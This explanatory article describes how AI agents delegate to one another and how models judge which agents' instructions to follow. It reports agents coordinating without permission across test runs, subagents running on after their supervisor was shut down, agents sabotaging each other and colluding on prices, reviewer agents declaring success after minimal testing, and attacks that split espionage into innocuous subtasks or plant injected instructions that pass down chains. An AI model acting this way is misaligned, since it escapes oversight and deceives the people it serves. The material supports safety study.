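# How AI systems direct other AI systems through chains of delegation

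## What is a chain of delegation between AI systems?

A delegation chain is a sequence of AI agents in which each one passes a task or a goal to the next. A person gives the task to the first agent. Every later agent receives it from another AI system and may never communicate with that person. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) date the first research on groups of interacting software agents to the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers in that tradition designed formal languages for messages between agents. Today's agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and mostly direct one another in ordinary prose.

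### The parts of a chain

An agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions with tools over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop. The model plans a step, acts (for example, by searching the web or sending a message), observes the result and plans again. Software around the model turns its text into actions and returns the results to it as text.

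Many agents can run on the same model at once. Each running copy of the model is called an instance. It has its own task and its own context, which is all the text available to it when it decides what to do. Two instances of the same model share their training, but neither has access to what the other has read unless that information is passed to it as text. According to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agents differ only in their context, their surrounding software and the underlying model.

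The principal is the person, organisation or agent on whose behalf an agent acts. Reid and colleagues use the word only for the human or organisation with ultimate authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, uses it for every party in the chain. It writes a chain as C = ⟨p₀, p₁, …, pₙ⟩, where p₀ is the human and each later pᵢ received its authority from pᵢ₋₁. The wider sense suits chains better, because an agent in the middle has a principal above it and is the principal of the agent below it.

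Suppose a person has to attend a meeting in Lisbon on Wednesday. She already has a plane ticket with a return on Friday, but she wants to be home by six on Thursday evening for her daughter's birthday. She asks agent A, her general assistant, to arrange the trip. A divides the job and assigns the booking to agent B. B cannot change the airline's records, so it asks agent C, which the airline runs, to change the reservation.

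A is an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. B is a subagent, an agent that receives its task from another agent. Each step from one agent to the next is called a hop, so this chain has two hops, A to B and B to C.

### Why people build chains

A could do most of this work alone. One reason to delegate it is that A's context is limited. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual page for subagents in its coding tool Claude Code, recommends using one when a side task would flood the main conversation with search results or logs. The subagent reads that material in its own context and returns a summary. The user can also give it fewer tools than the main agent has, or run it on a cheaper model. A fresh instance is also useful as a reviewer because it had no part in the work. As a rule of thumb, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in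 Claude Code* suggests delegating when a task requires exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent pieces.

The hop to C has a different motive, which is access. Only the airline's system can change the airline's records.

How much division of labour helps is less clear. Anthropic let 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, coordinating through a shared forum, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. With one model, the coordinating group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the independent agents found 21 while generating 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the code assigned to the independent agents, and within that code the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. However, the two methods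 found only 12 of the same flaws, and the agents in the group built tools and specialised. These agents worked as peers, not in a chain of command, so the result is more relevant to specialisation than to delegation.

Chains as long as the Lisbon one are also not yet common. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents to each other deliberately. Coding tools are the main exception. Elsewhere, one agent typically passes a customer's whole original request to a specialist agent, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

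### What passes at each hop

Delegation involves more than splitting up work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, include the transfer of authority and responsibility in their definition. A hop therefore carries a task, some information and some permission. In the Lisbon example it might go like this:

| Step | Task | Information | Permission |
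|---|---|---|---|
| Person to A | Arrange the Lisbon trip | Meeting on Wednesday; home by six on Thursday for the birthday; keep costs down | Her calendar, email and payment card |
| A to B | Move the return flight to Thursday, cheaply | Her name and booking code | Up to €200 on the card |
| B to C | Change this booking to the cheapest Thursday flight | Booking code and date | A credential that identifies B's software |

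C sees only the last row. It has no access to the conversation between the person and A, and B's message doesn't mention six o'clock or a birthday. If the cheapest Thursday flight lands at eleven at night, C books it and reports success. B's request contained no arrival time, so B has no reason to object.

Real systems work much like this. *AOrchestra* (2026), a design for an orchestrator that creates its own subagents, specifies the delegation call as a form with two required fields, the instruction and the model to use, and two optional ones, the context and the tools to allow. A Claude Code subagent also starts with a fresh context by default, although Claude Code offers a "fork" that inherits the entire conversation. The default subagent can load standing project files, but it does not see the user's conversation or the files the main agent has already read, and it works from a message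 that the main agent writes. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal agents, points out that this interface is flexible and people can read it, but the result depends on how well the orchestrator words the task.

When a chain crosses from one company to another, the agents on each side see less of the other side. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in 2025 for delegation between separately built agents, the client agent can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). B would see a public card describing C, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through. One of those states signals that C needs more input, so C could ask what time the traveller must arrive. The question would go to B, which would have to pass it up to A.

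A request can also reach the end of a chain without proof of who originally authorized it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes chains in which the final credential identifies the software making the request but not the user behind it. C can then verify that B sent the message, but not that the traveller wanted this change.

### Command, persuasion and copying

In the Lisbon example, A gets B to act by giving it an order. This is one of three ways one agent's text can end up steering another's behaviour, and they differ enough that a defence against one may have no effect on the others.

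A command works because of the sender's position. A need not give B reasons, because B's builders set it up to carry out what A assigns. In Claude Code, a subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as ordinary task instructions, including corrections sent partway through. But the software limits that authority so that no agent's message can count as the user's approval of an action or change a subagent's permission settings.

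C has no authority to give B orders, but it can persuade B by replying that Thursday flights often change and that a flexible fare would save a second fee. If B accepts the argument and buys the more expensive ticket, C has steered it. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses the word persuasion only for information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning. The paper calls it deception when C gives B false premises, and coercion when C threatens a harmful consequence, such as cancelling the booking. A threat can work even on an agent without feelings, because the agent still depends on tools and on finishing its task. All three count as inter-agent influence, which the paper defines as deliberate steering towards an intended outcome.

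Text can spread through a chain by being copied, even if it has no authority or good argument behind it. Suppose C's confirmation ends with a stock line, "Add our partner hotel to your itinerary." B pastes the whole confirmation into its report, and A saves the report in a shared travel file that other agents read. The line has now spread without any agent in the chain intending it. If one of the readers books the hotel because it wrongly takes the line as an instruction, this becomes a case of prompt injection. An attacker could also plant such a line on purpose, and the agents would pass it on just as unthinkingly.

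Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) make this distinction between copying and persuasion in *Mind Viruses*, their study of ideas that spread among agents. They observe that when a shared memory stores incoming text word for word, the architecture does the copying. Their experiments concern agents that adopt an idea and then promote it. Copying and persuasion can also alternate. In the experiments, the successful ideas led agents to write them into memory files, along with instructions to pass them on, so an idea one agent had accepted through conversation could reach later instances as stored text.

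### Sanctioned and unsanctioned chains

The chain from A to C is sanctioned, meaning that the operators of the systems set up its links or allow them. A chain is unsanctioned if agents form it without permission. If B had failed to change the ticket and then recruited a stranger's agent it found on a public message board to get into the airline's system, that link would have been unsanctioned, even though B was still working on its assigned task.

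Such links have formed in practice. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes agents coordinating when their developers meant them to work independently. In the largest case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves in July 2026. In another, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

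The boundary is not always sharp. Reid and colleagues describe a supervisor agent that its operator shuts down while the subagents it launched keep running, unseen. Those links began with permission but continued after it ended. They also describe the "confused deputy", an agent that uses its own permission on behalf of another agent that lacks it, assuming the request is legitimate. In that case, the link between the agents may be authorized even though the request is not.

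### Depth and fan-out

Two numbers describe the size of a chain. Depth is the number of hops from the first agent to the last, and fan-out is the number of agents that each agent directs. The Lisbon chain has a depth of 2 and a fan-out of 1, so A's request reaches two other agents. With a fan-out of 5 and a depth of 3, one request reaches 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents. In general, for a fan-out f greater than 1 and a depth d, the number is

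f + f² + … + fᵈ = f(fᵈ − 1) / (f − 1).

The total depends more on depth than on fan-out. Raising the fan-out from 5 to 6 increases the total from 155 to 258, while adding one more layer instead increases it to 780. Most of the agents are in the bottom layer. A directs only five of the 155 itself, and 125 are three hops away.

Products on the market allow trees of this size. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from the manual for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, gives a default depth of 5 and a default maximum of 5 active subagents per agent. Those settings allow at most 3,905 agents below the first, though other limits on running agents may apply first. Claude Code has tighter limits of three layers and normally no more than 20 subagents running at once, but it doesn't limit the total over a session, so a tree of 155 could still do its work in batches.

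Agents split work into more tasks at each level down the chain, then condense the reports at the same rate on the way back up. In OpenClaw, each agent receives reports only from the agents directly below it. The first agent in a full tree of 155 would therefore base its answer to the user on five summaries, which would consist mostly of summaries of other summaries.

### Two ways for a chain to go wrong

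The goal may change as agents pass it along. Reid and colleagues give an example similar to the Lisbon trip. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot forwards an accurate but incomplete request to a booking agent. To fill the gaps, the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true. It buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport, even though neither agent disobeyed or received a false statement.

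A harmful goal can also pass down a chain unchanged. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They argue that as a chain grows longer, a wide zone lets harm pass quickly down it, with each agent acting as an "unthinking router". Splitting a task makes scrutiny harder. Anderson says that a hacking group, which Anthropic exposed in November 2025, had Claude divide an espionage campaign into pieces that each looked harmless and didn't reveal the campaign's purpose. Other Claude subagents then carried out the pieces.

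Fixing one of these failures can worsen the other. An agent that passes on and follows its instructions exactly will lose fewer details, such as a birthday or an airport, but it will also pass on and follow instructions it should have refused.

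## Which ways of building multi-agent systems allow such chains?

How far an instruction can be passed depends on which agents can send messages to one another. Developers mostly choose among four designs and often combine them.

| Design | Who can direct whom | What passes between agents | How deep a chain can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with subagents | Each agent directs the agents it creates | A written task going down, a report coming back | Up to a limit in the software, if it has one |
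| Handoffs between specialists | The agent holding the job picks the next one | The job itself, with some or all of the conversation | As many handoffs as the agents make |
| Peers in a shared workspace | Any agent that writes can try to steer any agent that reads | Posts, files, code, open tasks | No built-in end |
| Agents of different owners | One agent makes a request, which the other can accept or refuse | A task, messages and results | Unknown to the agent that made the request |

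### An orchestrator with subagents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a research feature, added to the Claude chatbot that year, in which delegation goes only one hop deep. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, which search in parallel and report their findings. It combines the reports and decides whether it needs more subagents. At the end, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

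Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Early versions of the lead agent sent much shorter instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent also misjudged how many subagents a question needed, and sometimes created 50 for a simple one. Anthropic's engineers therefore added rules to its prompt to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

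On Anthropic's internal research test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many.

Much of the gain may come from those extra tokens. When Anthropic analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with the same token budget would be a fairer comparison, but it might not be able to use it. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that putting so many tokens into one context would have required abilities that the models of the time lacked.

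### Subagents that create subagents

The research system had one layer of subagents. Developers can easily add a second by giving the subagents the same tool for creating agents. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes a parent agent that talks to only two "feature leads". One of them receives the brief "Build the search feature" and divides it among three subagents of its own, for data, logic and the programming interface. The parent never sees those details, which keeps its context short but also prevents it from noticing a mistake in how the feature lead divided the work.

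Companies set very different limits on chains of delegation. Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions* covers Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's computers, and OpenAI's *Subagents* covers the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a feature for developers building their own products on OpenAI's models. The table lists the defaults in these manuals, along with those of Claude Code and OpenClaw.

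| Product | Layers below the first agent | Agents at work at once |
|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents (May 2026) | 1 | 25 threads |
| Codex (June 2026) | 1 | 6 threads |
| Claude Code (November 2026) | 3 | 20 subagents |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 subagents per agent |
| OpenAI's developer feature (July 2026) | No fixed limit | 3 subagents |

OpenAI advises Codex users to keep the limit of one layer unless they specifically need more, because a broad instruction to delegate can otherwise cause agents to repeatedly create more subagents. OpenAI's developer feature has no fixed limit on the tree's depth or total number of subagents. Its default limit of three active subagents applies to the whole tree, which slows a large tree down but doesn't limit its size. OpenClaw, by contrast, gives each orchestrator its own allowance of active subagents, so the number of agents at work can grow with every layer.

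The depth limits work by withholding tools, so they don't depend on agents following instructions. In Claude Code, an ordinary subagent in the bottom layer doesn't get the tool for creating agents, so it has to do the work itself and return a summary. OpenClaw withholds its tools in the same way.

However, these limits count layers of creation, and an agent can direct others that it did not create, so the chain of who directs whom may differ from the tree of who created whom. In OpenAI's developer feature, the root agent and its subagents can create, message and interrupt agents, wait for updates, and list the whole tree. They can also assign further work to any existing agent except the root. Some Claude Code subagents also start with a list of the other named agents in the session and a tool for messaging them. According to Anthropic, one subagent can use this tool to restart another that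 has finished, and in an interactive session the restarted agent then reports to the subagent that restarted it.

### Handoffs between specialists

A subagent reports back to the agent that created it. In a handoff, the first agent transfers the job to another, which either finishes it or hands it on again. For example, a company's agent might greet customers and pass refunds to one specialist agent and technical faults to another. Agentic Patterns' *Multi-Agent Patterns*, an online guide, lists handoffs as a feature of toolkits from OpenAI and Google.

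The developer usually decides which specialists each agent can hand work to, and the agents choose the route. A limit on layers would not stop a long series of handoffs, because a handoff creates no new layer. Two specialists that each treat a problem as the other's responsibility could pass a customer back and forth until a limit on steps or cost ended the run.

The first agent can pass on the whole conversation or a summary of it. In the Lisbon example, passing on the whole conversation would have included the birthday, but also much that the airline didn't need. Summaries are shorter and more private but lose details. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) compares the result to a game of telephone. In one of the company's experiments, agents specialised as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends dividing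 a job according to the information each agent needs. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the context behind the code.

Some apparent handoffs between subagents go through an orchestrator. For example, a Claude Code user can ask for one subagent to find slow code and another to fix it. The first reports to the main agent, which passes the relevant parts to the second. Both subagents are one layer below the main agent, but the finding has been passed on twice. Even a system with a single layer of subagents can therefore carry information, or a planted instruction, through a long series of agents.

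### Peers in a shared workspace

Peers have no standing authority over one another. According to Anthropic, members of an agent team in Claude Code message each other directly and can share a task list. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on one codebase without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into machine code) that can build a version of the Linux operating system.

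Agents can also delegate through a shared workspace, without choosing or even knowing who will take up the work. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build Prove2Me, the platform on which Claude produced the first computer-verified proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The platform stores mathematical statements in a tree linked by proofs, and agents work on different parts of it in parallel. If one agent reduces a hard statement to three easier ones, other agents can take those up. The proof took 11 days and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and Anthropic puts its length at about six billion tokens of output.

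Peers also have far more ways to influence one another than agents in a tree. A tree of n agents has n − 1 links from one agent to another. If all n agents can read and write in the same place, each could steer any of the others, which gives n(n − 1) possible directions of influence. The orchestrator and 155 agents in the earlier example have 155 links as a tree, but would have 24,180 possible directions of influence on a shared forum.

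### How well do peers coordinate?

Anthropic tested peer designs in August 2026. In the search for security flaws described earlier, all 45 agents received identical prompts, and no agent assigned the work. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The agents reviewed one another's findings on a forum, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on each finding. The group outperformed the independent agents partly because it searched longer and more widely. In this task, an agent that missed a flaw also did not undermine the others' work.

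Anthropic then set a harder task, giving groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent again had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared code repository. The researchers tried five Claude models and three prompts. The basic prompt told the agents to form teams. The second specified the teams, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. The third named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

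The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and players could not understand the interfaces. Coordination depended much more on the model. With 80 agents, groups running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but only because the agents mostly kept to their own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

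The chief executive didn't improve the game, but this is weak evidence about chains of command. Anthropic averaged its coordination measures over the three prompts and did not report how often agents followed the chief executive's assignments. The agents may have ignored a competent leader or followed a poor one. Still, the experiment suggests that naming one agent chief executive isn't enough to make 80 agents work well together.

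### Channels that nobody set up

Any place that agents share, even one not meant for messages, can become a channel if one agent can write to it and another reads it and acts on what it finds.

This happened in another of Anthropic's August experiments. Three instances of the same model had to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Each had its own machine, and the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. They soon took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, the agents left apologies in text files or in commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, and used them to arrange a truce. With the model Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

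A number can also be enough to coordinate behaviour. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. This matching is weaker evidence of steering than the truces, because agents running the same model tend to act alike anyway. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name.

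Outside these experiments, instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs, and the OpenAI agents of July 2026 used a message board. Commercial products provide similar shared spaces by design. In Anthropic's Managed Agents, each agent has its own conversation history, but all the agents in a session share a filesystem. A subagent can leave a file there for another to read, although neither can see the other's conversation. The file remains after its writer stops, so an instruction in it can reach an agent created later.

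Developers can close some of these channels by giving each agent a separate copy of the files, which Claude Code offers as an option. But the agents' work eventually has to be combined, and whatever combines it can also carry a message.

### Agents of different owners

Agent2Agent and similar protocols give agents from different companies a common format for requesting a task, tracking its progress and returning results. The receiving agent's owner decides which requests to accept, and credentials determine what the agent may do for the sender.

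Because the agent making the request can't see the other agent's plan, it also can't see whether that agent delegates further. In the Lisbon example, the airline's agent C could pass the payment to an agent D at a card company, and D could ask a fraud-checking agent E for approval. B would see only that the task was still in progress, not how many agents were working on it.

Limits inside each company's software don't cap the length of the whole chain. If the traveller's system and the airline's system each allow three layers below their first agent, a request could pass down three layers on the traveller's side, cross to the airline's first agent and go down three more. It would have made seven hops without breaking either limit.

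Forecasts about this design are also less certain. In 2025, Epoch AI expected AI companies to train their models to create and coordinate copies of themselves. It said that systems mixing agents from different companies, with competing interests, were vastly more complicated.

### How deep are chains in practice?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many layers real chains reach. The table above shows the default limits, several of which users can change, but a tool that allows three layers may rarely use more than one.

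Indirect evidence suggests that chains are short. Reid and colleagues found few deliberate connections between agents outside coding tools in mid-2026. A year earlier, La Malfa and colleagues had argued that most systems sold as multi-agent were really orchestrators and fixed workflows, in which agents interacted only because their initial instructions made them. Delegation seems to be common in coding tools. *The Oracle and the Firm*, on calv.info, reports that Claude Code has readily split research among subagents since at least Opus 4.1, and even more so with Fable 5. But those subagents could all be in one layer, each created directly by the main agent.

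The largest documented systems are better evidence for many agents working in the same layer than for many layers of delegation. Anthropic's *Articles* page lists a November 2026 account of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using a shared database. Counting layers would reveal little about such a system, because an idea can pass through dozens of agents in the same layer through the database.

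### The case for fewer subagents

The companies that sell these tools also warn against overusing them. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that some teams had spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well. In its own tests, several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent did for an equivalent task. They were also often slower, because a single agent does less work in total. Anthropic's 2025 report that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% compared running subagents and tool calls in parallel with doing the same work one step at a time.

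Anthropic still considered using several agents worthwhile when a side task would crowd the main agent's context, when work divides into independent parts, or when a job requires conflicting instructions or too many tools for one agent (often more than 20).

By October, Anthropic was advising developers to consider folding subagents back into the main agent. The summary on its *Articles* page says that this can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. The alternative to subagents is progressive disclosure, in which an agent starts with few instructions and loads more as it needs them. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives code review as an example. Claude Code used to carry detailed review instructions in every session, but Anthropic moved them into a separate file that the agent opens when it has code to review. The agent also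 looks up the full descriptions of some tools only before using them. One agent can then do work that might previously have required several specialists, without losing information in handoffs between them.

This weakens two of the three reasons for delegating, a crowded context and too many tools. Large groups still have an advantage on independent work, especially when a computer can check each piece. The software that verified the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem accepts or rejects each step, whoever wrote it, so agents can build on one another's work without knowing how it was produced. There is no such test for fantasy games or for the overall polish of a web browser. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a large group of agents building a browser from scratch for the coding company Cursor. The browser worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software".

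A separate reviewer can still be useful because it can test the result without knowing its history, so the handoff loses little information. Anthropic's main warning is that such reviewers tend to run one or two tests and declare success, so the instructions should require the full set.

Folding also works only within one owner's system. The traveller's assistant could absorb B, the booking agent, and remove one hop from the Lisbon chain, but it could not absorb C, which belongs to the airline.

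## Why does an AI follow instructions from another AI?

An agent follows another agent's instructions mainly because its developers built it to, because a subagent that refused every request from its orchestrator would be useless. But a language model receives instructions, reference material and remarks from other agents all as text in its context. It has to infer which of them carry authority, and it can be wrong.

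### Commands and data in the same text

Ordinary software usually keeps instructions apart from data. A spreadsheet doesn't delete a column because someone has typed "delete this column" into a cell. With a language model, the surrounding software joins instructions and data into one sequence of tokens, and the model works out its next action from the whole sequence. In the Lisbon example, when the booking agent B is halfway through its job, the sequence contains the standing instructions from B's builders, A's request to move the flight, the airline's fare rules and C's latest reply.

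Labels help a model tell the parts of a conversation apart. The October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, gives each message a role (OpenAI, 2025). The system role is for messages from OpenAI, the developer role is for the company that built the application, and the user role is for the person using it. The model's output has the assistant role, and results from programs such as a web search have the tool role. The application sets these roles, and the model can't change them. If a web page contains text posing as a user message, the model therefore still receives it as a tool result.

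But a role identifies the slot the text arrived in, and the slot may reveal little about who wrote the text. Developers can put any text into the developer, user and assistant slots, including "assistant" messages that the model never produced. They also use the user role as a catch-all for data they want to give the model. If B's software delivers A's request as a user message, the request has the same label as one the traveller typed herself. OpenAI acknowledges that a model inside another company's application can't determine whether it has a human user separate from the developer.

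The labels also depend on training to work. An operating system can stop a program from opening a file, but a role label is only more text that the model has learned to take into account, and learned habits sometimes fail. OpenAI measured how consistently its models follow the Model Spec as a whole and found 72% compliance for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't measure how often a model obeys the wrong sender, but they do show that the models regularly fail to follow the written rules.

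### Whom should a model obey?

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI calls root rules, have the highest authority. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and then default guidelines that context can override. Tool results, the model's own earlier messages and quoted text in anyone's message have no authority. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one.

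A model should ignore commands in text that has no authority of its own, unless someone with authority over the model has delegated authority to that text. A user who writes "follow the steps in this file" delegates authority to the file. Developers can build chains the same way, by telling one model to carry out whatever another assigns.

Within the limits set by the root rules, then, a model should check who sent an instruction before evaluating whether it is a good one. OpenAI defends this choice in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), arguing that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. Ranking instructions by source avoids that, but it also gives attackers a reason to make their text appear to come from a higher-ranked source.

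OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with the 2025 edition and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new edition adds that a model should not get round a restriction by delegating or by acting indirectly. For example, if B may spend no more than €200, it should not ask another agent to pay the rest of a larger bill. The new edition also treats manipulation by third parties as a separate category of risk, whereas the 2025 edition gave it as one example of how a model might come to pursue the wrong objective.

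Anthropic's constitution is the corresponding document for Claude. The version published in January 2026 lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, operators (who build products with Claude) and users. An AI can be an operator or a user, because these terms describe roles in the conversation. When one Claude instance directs others, it acts as their operator or user. It should treat their reports as information rather than instructions, as it should documents, search results and messages from agents that aren't principals. Claude should treat the agents it works with much as it would colleagues, with reasonable good faith but some guardedness.

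The constitution also covers second-hand approval. Delegation down a chain of agents cannot expand the authority to approve an action. If an agent that has no power to approve a payment tells Claude that the customer has approved it, Claude should treat this as a report that approval was given, and check it against other information if the action could have serious consequences.

| Message | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
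|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator's task | Authority of the role in which the software delivers it | Authority of an operator or user |
| A subagent's report | None, if it arrives as a tool result | None: it is information |
| A web page or an unknown peer's note in a shared file | None, unless someone higher up delegates it | None: it is information |
| A peer's word that a human has approved something | Depends on the role in which it arrives | A report of approval, which may need checking |

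The two schemes treat web pages and strangers the same way, but they can differ when an orchestrator corrects a subagent already at work. If the software delivers the correction as a tool result, OpenAI's ranking gives it no authority unless an earlier instruction told the subagent to accept such messages. Under Anthropic's rule, the orchestrator is still the subagent's principal, however its message arrives. OpenAI's approach is easier to check by machine but requires developers to put the message in the right slot, while Anthropic's relies more on the model to recognise who is speaking. This difference fits Mowshowitz's broader contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character, which he thinks the October revision widened.

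### How a sentence borrows authority

Both sets of rules assume that the model can tell where an instruction came from. In a chain, that information is easy to lose.

Suppose A, while planning the Lisbon trip, reads on a taxi company's web page that "Visitors should book an airport transfer before they fly." In A's context this sentence is a tool result without authority, and A can see which site it came from. A shortens it to "book transfer in advance" in its notes. Later A writes to B, "Move the return flight to Thursday and book an airport transfer." B's software delivers this as a user message, and B buys the transfer.

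The source of the advice was lost in two rewrites. A's notes left out the taxi company, and A's message turned the company's advice into an order. B has an accurate record that the order came from A, but no record of the taxi company. B also followed OpenAI's ranking correctly when it gave the taxi company's sentence A's authority, because quoted text has no authority under that ranking but plain text in a user message does.

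A may have weighed the advice and concluded that the traveller would want a transfer. Orchestrators are supposed to turn what they read into tasks, and in that case the order was A's own. But B can't tell whether A made a considered decision, copied a line from an advertisement or repeated a line that an attacker planted, because all three would reach B in the same words from the same trusted agent.

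Treating subagents' reports as information rather than instructions doesn't prevent this. If a subagent reads the taxi company's page and mentions the advice in its report, A correctly receives it as information. But A plans from those reports, and if it adopts the advice, it passes it to the next subagent as an instruction.

An instruction can also borrow trust from familiar software, without an orchestrator. Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, tested an agent that sorts the failures reported by Cypress, a tool for automatically testing websites. A note written by a customer ended up in a failure message, which went into the agent's prompt. An engineer would normally treat that message as output from the company's own testing tool, although a stranger wrote part of it. One of the three open models tested acted on the note in 156 of 165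 runs (95%). Mikhalev reports that the barriers around the agent contained the model's mistake. A single author's test of one set-up can't establish a general rate, but it shows how little protection a familiar source provides.

Text can also steer an agent without giving it a command. If a page falsely states that the airline has cancelled its Thursday flights, B may change its plan. Rules about whose instructions to follow won't prevent this, because B is responding to a supposed fact. The October 2026 Model Spec has a new subsection on this kind of material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

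Better judgement about people's wishes could also help against borrowed authority. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. An agent that knew the traveller's wishes might notice that she had never asked for a taxi, but B has never seen her conversation with A. The agents furthest from the human need this judgement most but usually have the least information to base it on.

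### Do models obey peers more readily than users?

In an early comparison, *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci et al., 2025) tested whether agents with access to a computer's command line would install and run malicious software when the request came directly in the prompt, through a document the agent retrieved, or from another agent. In the paper's first version, 7 of 17 models complied when the request was direct, 9 when it came through a document, and 14 when it came from another agent. Some models that had refused the direct request ran the same software when another agent asked.

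A later version of the paper gives weaker evidence that models trust other agents too much, because nearly every model it tested also gave in without a request from a peer. Of the 18 models, 17 gave in to the direct request, 15 to the document and all 18 to the peer. The gap between a direct request and a peer's request shrank from 41 percentage points to 6, so its size evidently depends on which models researchers choose and how they set up the requests. The percentages count models that gave in, and don't show how often each one did.

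Those models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison for the leading models of late 2026. The nearest figures concern prompt injection. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October results for that model. It scored 99.99% for robustness against direct attempts to override its chain of command and 97.13% against indirect attempts, which reach the model through outside content. If the second score meant that each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that resists one wording will probably resist it again, but an agent can read many pages, and any of them could contain an attempt.

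A model could score well on such a test and still trust its peers too much. It can protect itself from commands hidden in web pages by ignoring all of them, since it should always distrust their source, but it can't ignore every task from an orchestrator, which it should normally obey.

A better experiment would keep the wording, the requested action and the available tools the same and change only the apparent sender, which might be the user, the agent's own orchestrator or a peer with no authority over it. Researchers would then compare how often the agent complies with each sender. They would need to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because an agent that refuses a harmful request from a peer may refuse it from anyone, in which case the refusal has nothing to do with the sender. Harmless requests would also show whether the agent still does ordinary work for its orchestrator.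 If it refuses that work too, it has become safer but less useful.

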